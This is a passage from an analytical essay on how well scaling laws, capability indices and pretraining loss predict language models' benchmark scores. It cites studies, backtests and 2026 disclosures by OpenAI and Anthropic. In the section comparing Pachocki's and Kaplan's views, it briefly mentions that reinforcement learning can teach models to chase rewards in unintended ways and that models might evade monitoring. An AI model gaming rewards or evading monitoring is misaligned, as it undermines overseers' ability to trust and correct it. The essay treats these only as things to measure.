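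A version of the network given only past scores achieved about 90% of the improvement over the sigmoid curves. Adding average loss to those scores did not help, but adding the probabilities of individual tokens did, which suggests that averaging loses useful information.

### Why two studies reach opposite conclusions

Lourie and colleagues call scaling laws for benchmark scores unreliable, and Krajewski and colleagues, writing five months later, dispute that view. Both results can be right because the two groups tested different things under different conditions.

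The benchmarks overlap only in part. The set of 46 includes BoolQ, CommonsenseQA and BIG-Bench tasks, none of which is among Apple's twelve. Krajewski and colleagues themselves warn that scores on mixtures like BIG-Bench can rise in steps or even reverse. MMLU is also missing from the twelve, although the paper uses it elsewhere. The formulas differ too. The direct law can follow an S-shaped rise, so it can describe some tasks that Lourie and colleagues had to class as irregular.

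Scores near the level of guessing are noisy. Krajewski and colleagues measured that level by training ten very small models, then left runs close to it out of the fit because their scores varied too much and disturbed the curve. This is sensible for a laboratory whose models have already passed that level, but it removes the part of the curve where many tasks look irregular. They also report that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

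Some of the noise in small models may come from poor tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which shares its first author with the 2025 critique, varied how many combinations of training settings were tried for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations at each size, no scaling law for the loss was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were far more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. The experiments concern loss, so they do not prove that better tuning would make benchmark scores regular, but an irregular curve through badly tuned small models is weak evidence that the task itself is unpredictable.

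Averaging hides much of the variation. Krajewski and colleagues checked how well a model's score on each MMLU subject predicted its score on the whole benchmark. The R² was 0.99 for sociology, 0.40 for college chemistry and 0.24 for global facts, so scores on some parts of a benchmark can fluctuate while the total rises steadily. Lourie and colleagues saw more of this fluctuation because they looked at tasks individually, many of them narrower than MMLU.

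How far the curve is extrapolated also matters. The fitted runs at Apple span a factor of 2,000 in compute, and the furthest prediction is at 6.7 times the compute of the largest one, which extends the curve by a quarter of its length on a logarithmic scale. Few benchmarks whose scores are already rising can depart much from their trend over so short a range, whereas a classification of the whole curve includes any flat start or reversal.

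The more optimistic result therefore applies to a laboratory that has measured steady progress on a benchmark and wants to predict its next model's score. Lourie and colleagues describe the situation of a forecaster who has a new benchmark, or one on which every existing model is close to guessing. Existing models are often close to guessing on tests of dangerous capabilities, at least when a forecast would be most useful.

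### Choosing predictable tasks after the fact

Any of these methods can look better than it is if researchers choose the tasks after seeing the results. Suppose a method's errors on 100 tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points, so the average error is 5. If the researchers report only the 39 tasks with the smallest errors, the average falls to about 2, although the method has not improved. This can happen unintentionally, since a researcher may drop tasks that look "noisy" on a chart that already includes the large model.

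Xu and colleagues avoid the most obvious version of the problem because they use only the small models to select questions. They kept 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 77% in MATH, but only 53% in BBH, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. They then predicted the score for the whole benchmark, including the questions they had set aside, so readers can compare their errors with those of methods that use every question.

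Their other choices could introduce more bias. Replacing their clustering method with K-means, a standard one, nearly doubled the average error, from 1.55 to 3.06 points. Removing the allowance for guessing from the formula raised the error on BBH from 0.47 to 11.65. They scored these alternatives on the same 70-billion-parameter model that supplies the main result, so if any of those scores influenced the final design, 1.55 understates the method's error. Testing on a new model would be better. When they reused the groups of questions for a mixture-of-experts model, the average error was 3.11 points and the largest 8.11, though part of that increase must come from the change of architecture.

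The last step of their method converts a score on the predictable questions into one for the whole benchmark, using results from finished models made by others, such as Qwen2-72B. A developer who is catching up has such models to calibrate against, but a laboratory training the strongest model in the world has no finished model at that level.

A forecaster can guard against selection by naming the benchmarks and the rule for excluding tasks before the large model is finished, then reporting every result. Marin did the equivalent for loss by registering its forecasts in advance. The recent studies of benchmark scores all present their predictions together with the outcomes, so their errors are good evidence of what a method can do but weaker evidence of how it will do next time.

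### What an outsider can use

Forecasters without access to a laboratory's private training runs can reuse the methods but not the fitted constants, as results on GSM8K show. The Pythia curve for the fewest attempts levels off at E₀ ≈ 2, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 14% regardless of compute. A second formula, which uses parameters and tokens separately, puts the limit at about 2% and predicts the largest Pythia model's result about equally well. Krajewski and colleagues' models used similar amounts of compute, but their prediction errors on GSM8K (5.6 points, or 9.7% of the score) imply scores near 58%. A tenth of their training text was mathematical reasoning. The two groups also ran the test differently, but extending a compute curve from either result could not have predicted the other.

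When Krajewski and colleagues trained a series of models on C4 alone, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, though their scores on general question answering still followed the formula. These results suggest that the content of the training text can matter more than the amount of compute. Outsiders usually know roughly how much compute a leading developer has, but not what is in its training text.

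Suitable public data are also scarce. Schaeffer and colleagues chose Pythia because they knew of no other public family with enough sizes, enough checkpoints and a known number of training tokens for each. The neural predictor transfers better to unfamiliar models than a formula does, and anyone can train one from public runs. But it needs scores and token probabilities from the first fifth of the run it predicts, which a leading laboratory would have to supply.

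The other obstacle is how far the forecast would have to extrapolate. The largest run in the Apple study used 3.8 × 10²² operations. A model trained with 10²⁶ would use about 2,700 times as many, well outside the factor of 100 within which the Pythia forecasts were useful. The Apple curves also describe base models, so they leave out whatever post-training adds.

A developer can therefore achieve an average error of 2 or 3 points with its own pilot runs, and an outsider can expect to do worse. The forecast is most defensible for an average of several benchmarks, or for a single benchmark on which comparable models already score well above chance but still below the ceiling. These studies offer no reliable way to convert a loss into a score for a capability that no public model yet shows. An outsider who wants to forecast leading models has to give up the fixed recipe and fit curves across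 models from many developers.

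## Predicting scores across different developers' models

Outside forecasters have to test premise 2 on models that differ in training text, tokenizer, architecture and post-training as well as scale. Developers rarely publish these models' losses, and published losses are seldom comparable. In place of the loss, some forecasters use a value calculated from a model's size and amount of training text, while others use an estimate of its general ability inferred from its scores on several benchmarks. Both substitutes predict average scores fairly well, but two models with the same training compute can still score tens of points apart.

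### Converting every model to equivalent compute

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Owen used the Chinchilla law to estimate each model's loss from its parameter count and training tokens, then calculated how much compute a model with the best balance of size and training data would need to reach that loss. This amount of compute is the model's scaled compute.

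The conversion matters because many developers train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes a model cheaper to run. A hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, so the raw figure overstates the small model's position on the curve more than fivefold.

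Owen then fitted an S-curve relating scaled compute to benchmark score, leaving out the models at the top of the range, and used it to predict their scores. On aggregate scores for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MMLU, the mean error was 6 percentage points when predicting one order of magnitude ahead, and it was larger for predictions further ahead. Krajewski and colleagues had an average error of 2.0 points for models trained with one recipe, predicting somewhat less far ahead.

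Forecast errors varied much more on individual tasks. Epoch AI reports errors below 10% for over half of the tasks and far larger ones for a minority, particularly those scored by multiple choice. The forecasts still beat a baseline that used each task's average score. They were poor when the known models were still on the flat part of the S-curve.

This calculation uses a model's size and token count, not its measured loss, so two models that match on both get the same scaled compute even if one developer used much better text. The backtest therefore supports a looser version of premise 2, in which the loss estimated by a formula fitted to DeepMind's models roughly predicts a model's average score.

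### The BIG-Bench forecast and its outcome

If trends continued, Epoch AI expected BIG-Bench scores to pass 80%, its figure for human-level performance, at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations of scaled compute. It gave about a 90% chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10²⁶.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports BBH scores that can be compared with the forecast. The 405-billion-parameter base model, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, scored 85.9%. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on a similar amount of text and so with roughly a sixth of the compute, scored 81.6%. At face value, models passed 80% with about a tenth of the compute in the forecast. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BBH and developers had stopped including it in their reports.

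These scores may be inflated, however. Meta searched its training text for passages that overlapped with benchmark questions and flagged 95% of BBH. It estimated that the overlap raised the 405-billion-parameter model's score by 41 points and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 36. These estimates are probably too high, because Meta compared scores on the whole benchmark with scores on the 5% of questions it hadn't flagged, and chose the contamination cutoff that gave the largest significant gain. But even a much smaller correction would put the 70-billion-parameter model back below 80%.

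BBH was also easier than its name suggests. Kazemi and colleagues note that 8 of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers and that some questions have shortcuts. In one task about identifying shapes from drawing commands, for example, three commands of a certain type always meant a triangle. When they replaced every task with a harder one testing similar skills, the best general-purpose model scored 23.9% and the best reasoning model 54.2%. So the forecast was about right, or somewhat too cautious, about when models would reach 80% on BBH, but it was a poor guide to when they would master the kinds of reasoning BBH was meant to test.

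### Common factors behind many benchmarks

A forecaster can use a model's scores on easy, widely used benchmarks, rather than its loss, to predict its scores on other tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) did this with 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains by much the same method, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

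The study began with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column for each of eight benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the columns, called components, that capture the most variation between models. The first component was close to an average of all eight benchmarks and captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which put extra weight on reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. The 97% is less remarkable than the 80%, because it uses three numbers rather than one to summarise eight scores.

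Within each family, a component s rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

s ≈ u × log C + v.

The constants u and v differ between families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. A weighted sum of the three components, with the same weights for all families, gives the log-odds of the score on a new task, ln(Q / (1 − Q)), where Q is the share of correct answers. The score therefore follows an S-curve as the weighted sum increases.

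Ruan and colleagues also express each model's ability as the compute that Llama 2 would have needed to match it. If a model trained with 2 × 10²³ operations performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 10²⁴, its developer used compute five times as efficiently.

For their main test, they fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10²² operations, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions based on the components were accurate, in some cases even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly better than guessing. Predictions based on training compute alone were much less accurate on the same tasks. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024, and by September they had found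 that the curves also predicted the scores of 20 newer models well, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

They also predicted how well models act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools. Their predictions for GPT-4 were accurate, even though they were based only on models weaker than GPT-3.5. But the evidence is thin, since the held-out set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

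These results are good evidence that scores on different benchmarks move together across developers. Forecasters still need to predict a model's ability, because the method starts from the target model's own scores on the easy benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues raise this problem in forecasting models that don't exist yet. Nobody knows u and v for a new family until someone has evaluated some of its members.

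Pimpale and colleagues measured how much forecast accuracy depends on what the forecaster knows. They repeatedly fitted S-curves to the scores of earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

| Known about the later model | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Leading component of its other benchmark scores | 6.8 |
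| Rating from users' votes in Chatbot Arena | 8.0 |
| Scaled training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Knowing a model's other scores is therefore worth about a third of the error that remains when only its compute is known.

### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends the same idea to models evaluated on different benchmarks. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Suppose Ana scores 60% on one exam and Ben scores 60% on another. If enough other pupils sat both exams and did worse on Ben's, his exam was harder and he is probably the stronger pupil. Item response theory makes this comparison for all the models and benchmarks at once.

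In the ECI, the models are the pupils. Each has a capability, θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, moving from a capability of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same move raises it from 25% to 72%.

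The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A fitting program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The program doesn't use training compute or release dates, so comparing the index with either one later is not circular.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitted scores matched the real ones with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. This is a good fit for one number per model, but that number was estimated from the same scores, so the result isn't a backtest. The method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks on which nearly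 every model scores close to zero, so a forecaster who relied on it would expect progress too late.

The index replaces premise 2, "same loss, same score", with "same capability, same score". This does not always hold. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse.

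Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern with principal component analysis. The first component has positive weights on every major benchmark and explains about half of the variation in scores, well below the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. The share may be lower because the newer benchmarks are more varied and many missing scores had to be estimated. The second component has positive weights on computer-use tasks and negative weights on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The component's size is only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

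The article offers two explanations for why one component dominates. Models may have a single underlying ability, so improving it raises scores everywhere. Alternatively, the abilities may be separate, and developers may improve them all because customers want them all. Past scores would look much the same either way. If the abilities are separate, though, a forecast could fail when developers stop investing in some area, because scores there would stall while the index kept rising. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities.

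### The best score that a given compute allows

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that a good developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than fitting an average curve, which mixes carefully tuned models with poor ones. The researchers used about 5,000 existing sets of results and evaluated about 2,400 more models, nearly all with publicly available weights. Many of these models share a base model and differ only in post-training.

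For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. Their fit penalises a point above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a point equally far below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models, whereas an ordinary fit runs through the middle of the points. They again used an S-curve because a more flexible formula did no better on later models.

The study divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. It fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and compared that curve with the next period's models. If the curve still holds, about 98% of those later models should fall below it.

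| Benchmark | Content | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some early rise |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest MATH problems | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

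On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. A curve drawn far too high would also stay within 2 points, because the share can't exceed 100%. The fitting penalty reflects such errors, and it also stayed steady. Knowing the compute helped less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

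On MATH, later models kept exceeding the earlier curve. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of their data. These estimates hold the number of parameters fixed, but not the compute, so some of the rise probably comes from training small models on more text. By the end, small models nearly matched the best models on mathematics but remained well behind on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

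Post-training explains part of the contrast. Base models score close to the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro but fall far short of it on MATH and IFEval. A forecaster can therefore rely more on pretraining compute for knowledge tests than for tests where post-training raises scores a lot.

The tests cover only the range of compute that both periods share. They support the claim that a given compute budget keeps yielding about the same best score on some benchmarks for several months. They do not test whether the curve extends to a model with ten times more compute than any in the data, which forecasting leading models requires.

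### Separating compute from better methods

Newer leading models have had more compute and better training methods at the same time, and a curve fitted across them attributes some of the effect of the methods to the compute. The algebra is simple. Suppose capability depends on compute, C, and time, t:

θ = k × ln C + g × t.

Here k is the gain from compute under fixed methods, and g is the yearly gain from better methods. If compute has grown at a steady rate r, so that ln C = r × t, capability rises by kr + g a year, and the data determine only that sum. A large k with a small g fits the data as well as a small k with a large g, but the two give different forecasts if compute growth slows.

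Ho and colleagues estimate k from three Llama generations, because the models within each generation had the same recipe and differed in scale. They get 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year, but the factor ranges across generations from 1, meaning no progress in methods, to 50.

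The uncertainty in k makes a large difference to estimates of how much compute a capability gain requires. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. With methods held fixed, a gain of that size would take about 190 times the compute if k is 0.20, and about 6,300 times if it is 0.12.

Another way to separate the effects is to compare models that came out at the same time but used different amounts of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did so for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the log-odds of each model's MMLU-Pro score, adjusted for guessing, into four parts:

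log-odds = β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Differences in compute explain 32% of the variation between models, and 47% is residual. Even among models by the same developer, after allowing for the period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With a compute budget that would typically give a score of 50%, a model at the 10th percentile would score roughly 35% and one at the 90th roughly 65%.

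This spread is hard to reconcile with premise 2 for individual models if the forecaster knows only their compute. The slope also varies with the amount of compute. Among models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 1.10 in the half with less compute but only 0.47 in the half with more. At the lower slope, a model scoring 50% would rise to about 61%, so a forecaster using the overall slope would overestimate the gain.

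Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Greater compute added 2.9, partly offset by GPT-4.5's unusually low efficiency. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the calculation relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If that estimate were ten times too high and the slope stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall to about 2.1 and much of the apparent inefficiency would disappear. When the researchers excluded the 16 models whose figures came from this source, compute remained the main driver at the top, which supports the broad conclusion, though for a less advanced set of models. They also left out reasoning models, which use extra computation when answering, and report that including ten of them made progress at the frontier less dependent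 on scale.

Most developers no longer disclose training compute, so Pimpale and colleagues left it out of their forecasts of leading models. An estimate of training compute that is wrong by a factor of three would shift a predicted MMLU-Pro score near 50% by about 9 points at the average slope, which is more than the mean error in Owen's backtest.

### Practice for the test

Scores can also rise because developers prepare their models for a type of test, without including any of its actual questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. It includes adding question-and-answer material to the pretraining text, or choosing that text by how much it improves benchmark scores.

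"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of around 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap between old and new became too small to distinguish from zero.

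Two further experiments point to the same cause. Fine-tuning only the older models reproduced the kind of gap seen between old and new models. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities of full answers, but they did have one when the researchers reformatted the questions in the style of MMLU. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats.

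A curve fitted to older models would have predicted GSM8K scores 19 points too low for newer ones, even if their training compute were known exactly. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage in using compute came from training on data relevant to the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that when every model was fine-tuned on the same task-relevant data, scores followed compute more closely and smaller models showed abilities that had seemed to emerge only at large scale. However, outsiders can rarely apply this correction to the leading closed models, because it requires fine-tuning each base model.

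## Whether pretraining loss still tracks the leading models

Premise 3 is that leading models improve mainly by moving along the scaling curve, using more compute to reach a lower loss under a broadly similar recipe. Outsiders could hardly test this while the leading developers kept their losses secret. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026, Anthropic replied with its own on 4 December, and the two companies' science chiefs drew quite different conclusions from them. Losses have kept falling, but some of the largest gains in ability came while losses were almost flat, and growth in training compute explains less of the recent progress than premise 3 requires.

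### Pachocki's case for loss

In OpenAI's article, Jakub Pachocki treats pretraining as text compression, because a good predictor needs few extra bits to record what comes next. Post-training then draws out abilities the model already has, a process Pachocki calls elicitation. If surprising new abilities come from pretraining, forecasters should track pretraining loss.

OpenAI's history fits this account fairly well. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99 on OpenAI's code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, made good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI went on to train models specifically to reason. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came with losses below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it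 switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

This is weaker as a forecast than it looks, because OpenAI matched losses to abilities after seeing both. Du and colleagues likewise could find their threshold only from models that had already crossed it. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. Pachocki also predicts further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't specify which abilities, so no benchmark score could prove the prediction wrong.

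Pachocki admits several other limits. Losses are hard to compare across laboratories, and perplexity does not correspond directly to a task that anyone cares about. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test text. As models approach it, Pachocki expects progress to look slower while each small reduction in loss brings a larger increase in ability. If so, forecasters who convert loss to score with a formula fitted to earlier models would underestimate later ones.

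OpenAI's losses have also begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to them, one falling by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and the other by 0.156 nats a year since. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's window would take five or six months at the recent pace, compared with roughly three years at the earlier one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in small part to automation, though AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

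Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small, but thezvi doubts that this explains the acceleration. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 in the old units, and the tokenizer change would account for part of the apparent standstill after GPT-4. The choice of test text also matters, because a developer that trains on a larger share of code will probably lower its loss on code by more than it improves the model in general.

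### Equal losses, unequal models

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to models Anthropic uses only internally. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Kaplan then compared the losses of both companies' models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's results on many benchmarks in a single number.

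The table uses Kaplan's figures as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had no special training in reasoning, so the forecasts in the fourth column use a straight line through these two as a rough conversion from loss to index score. The score rises by 10 points as the loss falls by 0.028 nats, or about 0.36 points per thousandth of a nat. For the Claude models, whose losses are nearly identical, the forecast is the first model's score.

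| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Forecast from loss alone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Used for the line | |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Used for the line | |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 127 | 15.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 128 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 130 | Used as the starting point | |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 | 130 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 | 130 | 10 |

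An error of 21 points is very large, since 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public index. On the line, a score of 149 corresponds to a loss of about 0.84. At the pace Cotra and Denain found for the years before 2026, OpenAI would have needed nearly three years to get there from GPT-4o, but o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o.

Loss alone also ranks the four OpenAI models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 comes first by loss but third on the index. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

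These comparisons are not quite fair to Pachocki, because o3 has both a slightly worse base model and much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5. A cleaner test would put both base models through the same reinforcement learning, but neither company has published one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ less in post-training, and of those two, the model with the lower loss does have the higher score.

Premise 3, however, must hold for whatever models the leading laboratories release, including those with heavy post-training. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses despite being released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception. Premise 3 is false for OpenAI during that period. Pretraining loss has fallen again from GPT-5.3 onwards,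 so pretraining may again account for a larger share of progress.

### What Pachocki and Kaplan share

Much of the dispute is about the limits Pachocki proposes. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and that developers could game the measure. Kaplan also argues that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in unintended ways. Kaplan would rather combine a capability index with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

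They are closer on the facts. Both regard a lower loss as a real improvement in the base model and accept that large gains in capability can follow without any change in loss. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Pachocki's admission about chain-of-thought reasoning implies much the same.

The published figures do not show whether the base model limits what post-training can achieve. Pachocki's word "elicit" suggests that it does, since a developer can only elicit an ability that is already latent. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning on a given base model should eventually run out, and pretraining loss would again be a useful guide to capability over several years, even if it failed over one. If there is no limit, or if it is far off, a forecaster cannot rely on loss becoming useful again.

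### The compute behind the losses

A falling loss alone does not support premise 3, because it may come from a better training recipe. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining still yields gains, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of date. Supporting premise 3 requires that second chart, which OpenAI has not published.

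An outsider also cannot infer the increase in compute from the losses without knowing the loss floor for OpenAI's code. If the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.18, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, going from 0.91 to 0.76 under a fixed recipe would take about 13 times the compute with a floor of 0.50, about 40 times with a floor of 0.60 and about 120 times with a floor of 0.65. All three floors are compatible with Pachocki's expectation of reaching 0.68. The exponent for code may also differ, which would widen the range further.

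Anthropic's Sam McCandlish announced on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer, and that these include models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish also said that outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

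The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread that cites a later clarification by McCandlish. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov guesses that some of the Opus models had about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that comes to 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below Anthropic's ceiling, though Nesov revised the guess after seeing the ceiling.

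That ceiling of 10²⁶ operations is 2.6 times the compute Meta used in 2024 to train Llama 3's largest model, which was about 3.8 × 10²⁵. At 20 tokens per parameter, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts that this extra compute lowers the loss by only 0.012 nats. The slopes that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 for their capability index also imply a small gain, between 0.12 and 0.19, compared with a gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. So a forecaster who knew only the exact compute of these Claude models would have expected them to be slightly better than an open model from two years earlier.

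Earlier GPT generations were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last, Transformer reports, but GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimate. One reason was a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. The other reason was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected the decline to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

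### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The usual way to repair the scaling law is to replace compute with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by an efficiency factor. The factor measures how many times as much compute an older recipe would need for the same result. If a new model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations and last year's recipe would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, the factor is 3.3. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses these invented numbers to describe how AI companies probably measure their own progress.

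Estimates of the annual gain from algorithmic progress vary a good deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a gain of 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). That paper measures loss, while the later study by Ho and colleagues measures capability and put the gain at about 6 times a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies.

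Over three years these rates compound to factors of about 23, 216 and 1,000. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then be equivalent to a run of 2 × 10²⁷, 2 × 10²⁸ or 10²⁹ operations with 2023 methods. The efficiency gain is much more uncertain than the compute itself, at least for a developer that has disclosed its compute.

The efficiency factor also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest came from changes whose advantage grows with scale, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older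 type of network, to transformers. Once they allowed for this, they could explain a factor of 6,930.

A little algebra explains why scale makes such a difference. Suppose that under the old recipe the loss above the floor is A₁ × C^(−α₁), and under the new one it is A₂ × C^(−α₂). The old recipe matches a new model of compute C when it uses

(A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁)

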